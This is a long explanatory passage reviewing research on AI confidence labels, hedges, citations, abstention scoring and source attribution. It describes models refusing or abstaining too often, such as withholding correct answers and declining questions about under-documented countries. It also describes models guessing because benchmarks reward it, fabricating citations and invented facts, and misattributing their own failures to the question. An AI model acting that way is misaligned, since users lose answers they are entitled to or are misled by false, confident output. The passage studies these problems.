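The newest evidence on language models comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which studied 489,283 AI assistant answers from real conversations, along with the user's next message after each. In about 369,000 of these cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

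Among those answers, 31.9% mentioned research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The 31.9% is probably too high, because the researchers' word patterns also matched some phrases that did not refer to an authority. The corrected figure is about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. That share may be too low, since the saved records do not keep every link that users saw. Even so, assistants often referred to authorities without giving anything to look up, much as remedy books did with *probatum est*.

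Users accepted 71.3% of the answers without visibly questioning them. They either checked the rest, by asking something like "What is your source?", or challenged them, by saying the answer was wrong or offering a correction. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. These differences are small, but they were clearer in technical help, where uncertain answers drew more checks and fewer challenges. A user whose printer won't work may take "it could be the driver" as an invitation to find out more.

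Answers with web addresses drew more checks and more challenges than those without. Links may make people suspicious, or assistants may give them more often on contested subjects. An observational study can't separate these explanations. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the replies, though a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for checks and challenges. They could not see whether a user who seemed to accept an answer had looked it up in another window.

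### Labels on a single answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates or how much of the blood-pressure drug labetalol to take. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong answer on labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high.

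Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw one of these additions:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

The researchers attached signs of high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers 3.77 on average when they saw high confidence and 3.62 when they saw low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. So the signs of confidence affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did, even though they were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

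The type of addition also slightly affected trust in the chatbot. Plain confidence labels and source icons produced the most trust, and percentages the least. After the researchers told people whether the answer was right, trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones, and the type of addition no longer made a detectable difference.

The labels can still matter outside an experiment, where nobody tells the user the truth a minute later. A patient who looks up a dose has to decide while the label still has its effect. People in the experiment made no such decision, so it measured trust and belief but not reliance. Each person also saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the chatbot's high confidence usually meant that it was right.

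Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Even a calibrated score would mislead readers who misunderstood what it measured.

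### Hedges in the right place and the wrong place

A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that weakens a statement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compares two ways of adding hedges to an AI partner's statements. In the first, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged only the wrong statements. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the right statements hardly changed.

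No real system can identify all its errors exactly. In the second version, the model hedged when a measure of its own uncertainty was high. Of the 42 statements it hedged, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, which could have been chance, and acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%. At those rates, a person working through all 42 would accept about five fewer wrong statements and reject about five more right ones. Whether the hedges helped overall would depend on which mistake did more harm.

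Acceptance of the wrong statements that the model failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. This is what one would expect if people take a missing hedge as a sign that the statement is sound.

Experiments on older models help explain why placement matters so much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers could also see the probability the model gave its answer, which users do not normally see.

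For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities contained information about their reliability that the usual wording of their explanations did not convey.

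Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, people's confidence was closer to the truth. This was a calculation from existing results, so it does not show how people would respond to a system that always matched its words to its confidence.

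The exact wording of a hedge strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although few writers would see much difference between those two phrases. A developer who chooses hedges by how they sound may therefore change users' behaviour without meaning to.

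### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that best separates the three outcomes. The researchers asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The others saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which included links and were wrong on four of the eight questions. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

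| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges on half the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is trustworthy, out of 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 |
| Confidence in the system's answers, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 |
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% |

The first two rows concern trust in the source. People thought the hedging system was as honest and able as the other one, but they were less keen to use it. One complained that it was too "non-committal". This is awkward for a company, because people were least keen to use the version that helped them most. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance, and did not make people less willing to use the system.

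Hedges placed at random made people more accurate because the system was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution helped. In the group with first-person hedges, people gave the right answer 3.0 percentage points less often when a hedge fell on one of the system's right answers, and 8.4 points more often when it fell on a wrong one. At those rates, random hedges would do more harm than good if the system were right more than about 74% of the time. This is a rough figure from an exploratory analysis, and people might respond differently to a system that was usually right.

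The group without AI answered correctly 74.2% of the time, and answered faster than the group whose AI did not hedge. Hedging therefore undid most of the harm from a bad AI, but people were still better off without it.

People in this experiment could search the web when a hedge worried them, and 13 of them wrote that they had done so. In the multiple-choice part of the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had only the model's answer and their own knowledge. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them judge better which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model had been right 39% of the time. Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful can only guess unless they have a way to check it, as a captain does by taking a sounding where a chart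 says "sounding doubtful".

### Citations, relevant and random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer. Others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

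Answers with no citation scored 7.73 for trust on average, those with one scored 8.10 and those with five scored 8.17. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. The evidence is thin for Ding and colleagues' claim that even random citations raised trust. After allowing for people's age, education and so on, a relevant citation added 0.39 points and a random one about 0.13, but they did not test whether that 0.13 differed from zero. Their only direct comparison with uncited answers covered answers whose random citations people had looked at, and these scored no higher.

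Relevant citations probably raise people's ratings a little, and random ones raise them less, if at all. Because people rated each answer separately, the ratings are closer to a measure of belief in the answer than of trust in the chatbot. A citation that adds 0.39 points to a false answer's rating does harm, but the ratings would not show this because the study did not record which answers were right.

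The chatbot wrote its answer first and then searched for pages that resembled it, so even the relevant citations were not its sources. Participants who saw a number in brackets after an answer could not have known this.

In a 2025 experiment that Warren and colleagues summarise, Kim's team later tested how sources affect people's reliance on AI. Sources made people more confident in their own answers. People who checked the sources also became better at judging when they could rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too often.

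### Which device moved which outcome

In this table a dash means that the experiments described above give no result for that outcome.

| Device | Trust in the source | Belief in the statement | Correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range (van der Bles and colleagues) | Little or no change | Little change | – |
| Doubt in words (van der Bles and colleagues) | Small fall | Small fall | – |
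| High or low confidence label (Warren and colleagues) | Small effects, gone once people knew the truth | Slightly higher with a high label, whether or not the answer was right | – |
| "I'm not sure, but" at random (Kim and colleagues) | Opinion of the system unchanged, willingness to use it lower | Lower | Better, with a system that was wrong half the time |
| Hedges only on errors (*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*) | – | Lower for the errors | Better |
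| Longer explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | – | Higher | No better at telling right answers from wrong |
| Relevant citations (Ding and colleagues) | – | Slightly higher | – |

The reliance column has the fewest entries because reliance is the hardest to measure. To measure it, researchers need to know which statements are false and give people a decision to make. Putting a rating scale at the end of a page takes much less work, but a confident liar could get high ratings.

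### Who checks, and whether checking means distrust

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. To look, they only had to hold the mouse over the citation number, which showed the web address. Those who looked tended to trust the answer less. The researchers had predicted this from a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic alone with the car.

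But participants chose when to check the citations, so the figures do not show that checking lowered their trust. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or a strange answer may have caused both the doubt and the checking. People who found a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less, which counts against the idea that checking itself lowers trust.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the assumption that people check because they distrust. It points out that classic studies of automation had people accept or reject a single recommendation, whereas chatbot users rephrase questions and combine parts of several answers. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 58.5% said they double-checked to be sure of the facts for themselves, and 52.2% said they did so before passing information on. Careful people could do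 either out of habit, even if they trust the system well enough.

In the same survey, only 39 people said they never verified AI answers, but people seem to check less than they say. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine AI systems and asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. Even so, with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students hovered over references at a rate of about 22% and clicked on them at about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the systems above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but these are far above the one click in 300 page views on Wikipedia, where nobody had asked readers to judge anything.

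Some people are willing to trust AI summaries without checking them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that summarises research papers, and 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust it more, which makes sense, since checking the summaries would use up the time saved.

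Kim and colleagues compared what people said with what they did. Depending on the group, people reported basing 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. The gap may come partly from faulty memory and partly from people who counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

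## When a language model should decline to answer

Users accept most AI answers without visibly questioning them, so developers cannot count on users to catch the false ones. Instead, the model can decline when it is likely to be wrong. But a model that declined whenever it might be wrong would answer too few questions to be useful, so developers need a rule for when an answer is good enough to give.

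### The scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, approach this as a problem of marking exams. In the preprint, which OpenAI released in September 2025, they propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, telling the model what it is, and marking each response as follows:

- a right answer scores 1
- "I don't know" scores 0
- a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*).

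If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2). A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should decline. With a 90% chance it would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. The penalty can be set to match the harm a mistake does. A penalty of 99 points gives a threshold of 99%, the same threshold as for printing the doubtful spring on Ostrey.

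Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never scores higher by declining, however unsure it is. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average, and even a random guess at someone's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point.

Some exams for people, such as India's entrance test for engineering colleges, deduct marks for wrong answers, and candidates are told this in advance. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for language model tests to include the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise a developer has to guess how cautious the examiners want the model to be, and a model that suits one test will answer too often or too rarely on another. If the instructions give the threshold, one model can do best on every test by adjusting to it. Testers can check whether the model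 adjusts by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether it makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

### Why models guess

To prove that the first stage of training produces false statements, Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. They consider a mixture of true and false statements in equal numbers. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, so a simple program can sort the mixture by labelling a statement true if its probability is above a certain cut-off. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the program's error rate. If the program mislabels 10% of the mixture, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false.

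The result assumes that there are many more plausible false statements than true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. It also assumes that the model is well calibrated, as models tend to be after this stage. A model could avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would then imitate human writing very poorly.

Later training could teach the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a false statement. In four of the ten, another language model marks the answers and may accept a wrong answer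 that sounds confident.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with the results of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table adds their scores per 100 questions under the proposed rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

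The older model, o4-mini, looks slightly better if only right answers count, but it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. With either penalty, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

The comparison also suggests that benchmarks do not force developers to build models that guess. OpenAI released the more cautious model even though it scored two points lower on accuracy in this test. But a company whose model is slightly behind a competitor's may be reluctant to give up two points.

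### Scores in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers to difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This sets the threshold for answering at 0.5, because a model gains on average only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

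In November 2025 even the best models scored just above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). On the version of the test launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Models also do about as well on the firm's private questions as on its public ones, so they have not simply memorised the answers.

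Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the firm reports that 11% of the questions it does not get right receive wrong answers, and the rest receive partial answers or refusals. Together with its net score, this implies that Carbon gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable would lead by 9 points if there were no penalty for errors. With a penalty of 3 per error, Carbon would score in the mid-40s and Fable close to zero, though Fable might decline more often if its instructions included the penalty.

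A model can also have a low error rate even if it can answer very few questions. On an earlier version of the results page, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. This tiny model hardly ever gave a wrong answer, but it could presumably give few right ones, so it would rarely be useful for a trivia question.

### Questions with no good answer

Every question in those tests has a right answer. People also ask questions that no model can answer as they stand. For example, a dog's owner may say that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

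*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others omit a necessary fact, leave the user's intent unclear or have answers that may have changed since the model's training. The researchers created some of the mathematics questions by deleting the facts that came before the final question.

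"AbstentionBench" tested 20 models, all now outdated. The models were best at declining questions with no known answer, and they almost never declined on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that a fact was missing but supplied one in its final answer.

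The researchers also tested one family of models after each stage of its later training. The stage that rewarded the models for answers a program could verify as correct made them less likely to abstain. This fits the argument about benchmarks, since rewarding only right answers also makes guessing worthwhile.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models would describe things that do not exist. They made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of text with more than two trillion words and word fragments. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated.

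Six widely used small models wrongly accepted or described an invented thing 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern on a sample of invented terms, with rates of 2.8% and 35.0%. Similarly, a traveller who asks how high the Mountains of Kong are is more likely to get a false answer than one who asks whether they exist.

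None of these models is among the newest, and some of the failures are debatable. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could reasonably guess what a doctor would mean by the phrase. This objection is much weaker for an invented battle, because a model cannot work out the battle's date from the words. Jung and Gonen also acknowledge that a term missing from their text collection might still exist.

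Training a model in a specialist field did not reliably help. A medical version of one model failed less often than the general version, 47% against 90%. But a medical version of another model failed more often than its general version, and a legal version did worse still, at 90% against 64%. A lawyer might trust the legal model more because of its training, even though it was more likely to explain a legal term that does not exist.

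### An extra option on a medical exam

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice questions for doctors. They gave some questions an option to abstain, removed important details from others, and did both to a third set. Adding the option made models less certain and more likely to abstain, and had a much larger effect than removing details. Using larger models or instructing models to reason step by step helped little.

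People with the relevant training then judged a sample of the questions with missing details and thought a model should abstain on 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages would be consistent with a sample of 49 questions in which the model should have abstained on 38 and abstained on 7, including 5 of those 38.

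The model rarely abstains unnecessarily, as Machcha and colleagues conclude, but mainly because it rarely abstains at all. On average, about 5 of 7 questions picked at random from the 49 would also call for abstention. The sample is too small to show whether the model chose well, but the model clearly missed most of the cases in which a doctor would have wanted more information.

### Signs that a model does not know

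To follow the scoring rule, a model or its developer needs to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The easiest way is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the percentages GPT-5 mini gave this way differed from its actual success rate by about 17 points on average.

A model's confidence figures can be useful even when they are too high, if right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, and less often at lower stated confidence. A developer who wants only answers that are at least 75% likely to be right can have the model answer only when its stated confidence is at least 95%. The developer has to find this cutoff by testing the model on questions with known answers, and it may not hold for other kinds of questions.

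Another estimate comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities. Zong and colleagues could use them for an openly available Llama model but not for GPT-5 mini or a Gemini model, which they accessed through the companies' services.

Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it the same question several times. If it gives a different birthday each time, it probably has not learned the date. The answers should be compared by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's the French capital" are the same answer. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced a measure of this variation called semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings become more varied. For ten answers, it is 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings and about 3.3 bits if all ten differ in meaning.

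Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, when the right answer is 1. Ten answers from one model are a little like ten charts copied from the same original, because whatever caused an error in one answer is likely to cause it in the others.

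Developers can also look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. In March 2025 Anthropic described part of a mechanism that affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It involves features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can connect with particular concepts. One group of features is active by default and makes the model more likely to say that it can't answer. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress this group and the model answers. When the researchers used an invented name, Michael Batkin, the group stayed active and the model declined. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

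This suggests that some hallucinations arise when a name is familiar enough to turn off the default but the model does not know the fact the user wants. The same mechanism might also help explain why models describe invented things whose names are made of familiar parts. However, Anthropic traced it in only a few examples in one model.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Developers can try to change when a model abstains by changing its instructions. With I-CALM, the method Zong and colleagues propose, developers ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, give it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and tell it how each outcome is scored. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 0.4, that is,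 when *p* is above 70%.

The researchers tested this on questions about obscure facts. Whenever a model declined, they made it give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table converts their results for GPT-5 mini into numbers per 1,000 questions and adds scores under the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
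|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 453 | 517 | 30 | −64 | −1,098 |
| "Say 'I don't know' when uncertain" | 226 | 64 | 710 | 162 | 34 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 436 | 200 | −164 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 164 | −236 |

The researchers set the confidence cut-off to let through as many answers as I-CALM did. The cut-off did slightly better for this model, but on average across three models, I-CALM was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

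Zong and colleagues criticise the plain instruction to say "I don't know" as too cautious, because GPT-5 mini gave only 47% of the answers it would have got right. Whether that is too cautious depends on the penalty for an error. At a threshold of 0.75, the plain instruction is the only one of the four methods to score above zero. It even outscores I-CALM, by 446 points to 338, under the payoffs stated in I-CALM. A model that followed those payoffs exactly would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was right on only about 65%.

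The plain instruction also has unpredictable effects. A small Llama model given this instruction answered only 2 of every 1,000 questions, while a Gemini model answered 704. Developers should therefore test an instruction on each new model, even if it worked well on another.

### What nobody knows and what this model does not know

When a model says only "I don't know", the user cannot tell whether to look for the answer elsewhere, just as a captain who finds a blank on a chart cannot tell whether to buy another chart. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions to test whether the models could give the reason for declining. A model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous, incomplete or had no single objective answer, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question had an answer that the model could not work out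 or recall.

Ren and colleagues scored each kind of reply from 0 to 100, combining the share of relevant cases the model identified with how often it was right when it used the label. For "Model Uncertain", the relevant cases were answerable questions that the model had failed to answer correctly. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for identifying flawed questions but only 29 for identifying its own limits. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 70 and 4 respectively.

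Reasoning before answering often made this worse. On mathematics problems, the largest Qwen3 model in the test scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits. The version that reasons at length solved 80.0% of the problems, compared with 78.9%, but scored zero for recognising its limits because it never correctly attributed a failure to itself. Ren and colleagues suggest that such models learn to treat every problem as solvable, so when they cannot find a solution they attribute the failure to the question.

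Their first category still combines two situations that a user would want to distinguish.

| Why the model cannot answer | Example | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves something out | How much medicine should I give my dog? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| Nobody knows | How deep is the water off a coast that no one has surveyed? | Tell the user that no answer is available |
| The model does not know | What was the title of a little-known scholar's dissertation? | Search, or suggest where to look |

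If a model replies "Data Uncertain" to the question about the dog, the user may give up when supplying the dog's weight would have been enough. But Ren and colleagues' division is useful for a model with a search engine, because searching will help with the question about the dissertation but won't reveal the dog's weight.

They also trained two small Qwen3 models to make the distinction. They rewrote mathematics problems so that some lacked necessary information, then rewarded the models more for choosing the right kind of uncertainty than for making up an answer. The models improved on factual questions as well as mathematics, and their answers remained as accurate as before. The improvement on factual questions is encouraging because nobody could write training examples for every subject a model might not know.

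### Less specific answers

A model that can't reliably give an exact date may still be able to give the season. The OpenAI preprint contrasts the overconfident answer "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and describes the ideal as the most useful response that reaches the stated confidence threshold. The model can estimate the probability of a broader answer by adding up the probabilities of the specific answers it covers, as in naming a beetle from a photograph.

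Suppose a model gives a 45% chance that a bridge opened in 1962, a 20% chance for 1961 and a 15% chance for 1963. If it should answer only when an answer has at least a 75% chance of being right, it should not say "1962", but it can say "between 1961 and 1963", which has an 80% chance. That range is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the bridge is older than a nearby motorway from 1975, though someone planning an anniversary would still have to look up the year.

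For multiple-choice questions, Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, which produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one. First they ran the model on questions with known answers and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer. Suppose that probability was at least 0.12 on 90% of the questions. For a new question, the list would include every option with a probability of at least 0.12. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the list contains the first two.

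About 90% of such lists will contain the right answer, even if the model is overconfident, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. But this is an average, so the lists could contain the right answer nearly every time for common diseases and much less often for rare ones. Machcha and colleagues used the length of each list to measure uncertainty and did not show the lists to doctors, although a doctor might find two likely diagnoses more helpful than an abstention.

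Tests need to give credit for less specific answers if developers are to train models to give them. Artificial Analysis counts partial answers as neither right nor wrong. A marker who wanted to reward "between 1961 and 1963" would have to decide how much credit to give it compared with "1962", and the right amount would be different for the anniversary and the motorway.

A model can also decline the question and offer related information, but that information may be false. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies in which models had declined to describe an invented thing. About 17% of them contained a false statement about something else, such as a related concept. A user who has just seen the model admit ignorance may be more inclined to believe the rest of the reply.

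### Answers lost and gaps that nobody sees

Any threshold for declining will withhold some correct answers. In the PhantomBench tests, the models that were best at declining questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about common real ones. The loss matters most to people who have nowhere else to ask. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who needs to know the deadline for claiming damages. A person with a lawyer loses nothing if the model declines, but someone who cannot afford one could miss the deadline because the model gave a wrong date or no date at all. For that person, the best response may be to give the date, say that it is uncertain, and advise checking it with the court that day.

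Abstentions are also harder to notice than blanks on a map. Everyone who opened d'Anville's map of Africa, even people interested only in Egypt, could see how much of it was white. A language model's user sees a gap only after asking about it. If a model declines most questions about one country's courts, people in that country may notice, but users elsewhere will not. Only the developer can see the whole pattern, by collecting the declined questions and sorting them by subject.

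When a model leaves an uncertain detail out of a longer answer, the user may not realise that anything is missing. For example, a model writing a short biography can reduce its errors by omitting a birthplace it is unsure of. This is reasonable, but someone who needs the birthplace won't know whether the model left it out because it was doubtful or because it seemed unimportant.

### Who gets fewer answers

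Models are most likely to get facts wrong when those facts appear rarely in the training text, so a cautious model should decline more questions about places and people that few have written about. Jung and Gonen found that models treated rare real things much more like invented things than like common ones. How often a model abstained on rare things had a correlation of 0.76 with how often it abstained on invented things, but only 0.32 with how often it abstained on common ones.

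Suppose a well-calibrated model answers only when it is at least 75% confident, and people ask it 1,000 questions about each of two countries. It might answer 800 about a country that fills many books and websites, but only 300 about a country with little published text. This gap arises even though the model applies the same standard to both countries, whereas d'Anville's blanks were uneven because he trusted some kinds of report more than others.

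Lowering the threshold for the second country would give its people more answers, but more of them would be wrong. Giving the model better documents about the country, if they exist, would help without adding wrong answers. Web search may not be enough. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps models decline questions about invented things, because it finds nothing. They warn that in languages other than English, it may also find too little about real things, so a model could decline questions it should answer.

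Researchers still need to measure how large these differences are in current models. The medical study by Machcha and colleagues, for example, used only English questions, so it cannot show whether a doctor working in another language would get more abstentions or more errors. More errors are a real possibility, because partial knowledge of a language can make it harder to judge when to abstain. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

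## Tracing a language model's statements to their sources

Users of a language model may want to know where an answer came from. The compiler of the Ostrey entry could go back to a drawer of letters, but a model has no such record of its sources. Developers can give it documents to consult, but it may cite one that does not support its answer.

### What training does to source marks

Suppose the training text contains 40 pages about the spring on Ostrey. One is the whaling captain's logbook, which describes a trickle after rain, and another is an article pointing out that the captain was the only witness. The other 38 are travel pages that copied "Ostrey has fresh water" from one another. Training on each page makes its words slightly more probable, so the model will probably write that Ostrey has fresh water, as most of the pages do. Nothing in the model records that the 38 travel pages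 had one origin. People also missed a shared origin when they counted the datasets that showed Sandy Island.

Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, but this misses claims that people have repeated in different words. They also tend to reduce web pages to plain text, which drops most of the layout and would have erased the difference between Tao Hongjing's red and black inks. Phrases such as "the captain says" reach the model as ordinary text, but it may leave them out of its answer.

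Language models retain some attributions because their training text repeats them. A model can usually say who wrote a famous line of poetry, since thousands of pages print the name beside the line. If a user asks for the source of a more obscure claim, a model without search may make one up. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links or made-up titles and authors.

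Invented references have also entered the literature that people and models consult. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers published since 2023. They made up only about one in 24,000 of the references audited, but the rate had risen more than twelvefold. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but this does not prove that the tools caused all of it.

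### Search, read, write, cite and check

The main remedy is to give the model documents when the user asks a question. A careful system searches for pages, reads them, writes an answer, attaches a citation to each statement and then checks the citations, though each of these steps can fail.

The system may answer without searching the web at all. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their developers' programming interfaces. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3% of them. The answers it gave without a search averaged more than 1,300 characters and had no citations. Perplexity's Sonar searched every time because it cannot skip the search.

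A search can also find an unsuitable page. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, describes how Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as if it were news, and its link led to a newspaper video that contained none of the information in the answer.

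A model can misread a suitable page. In the same study, Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were meant to punish the two countries for not doing enough against fentanyl trafficking.

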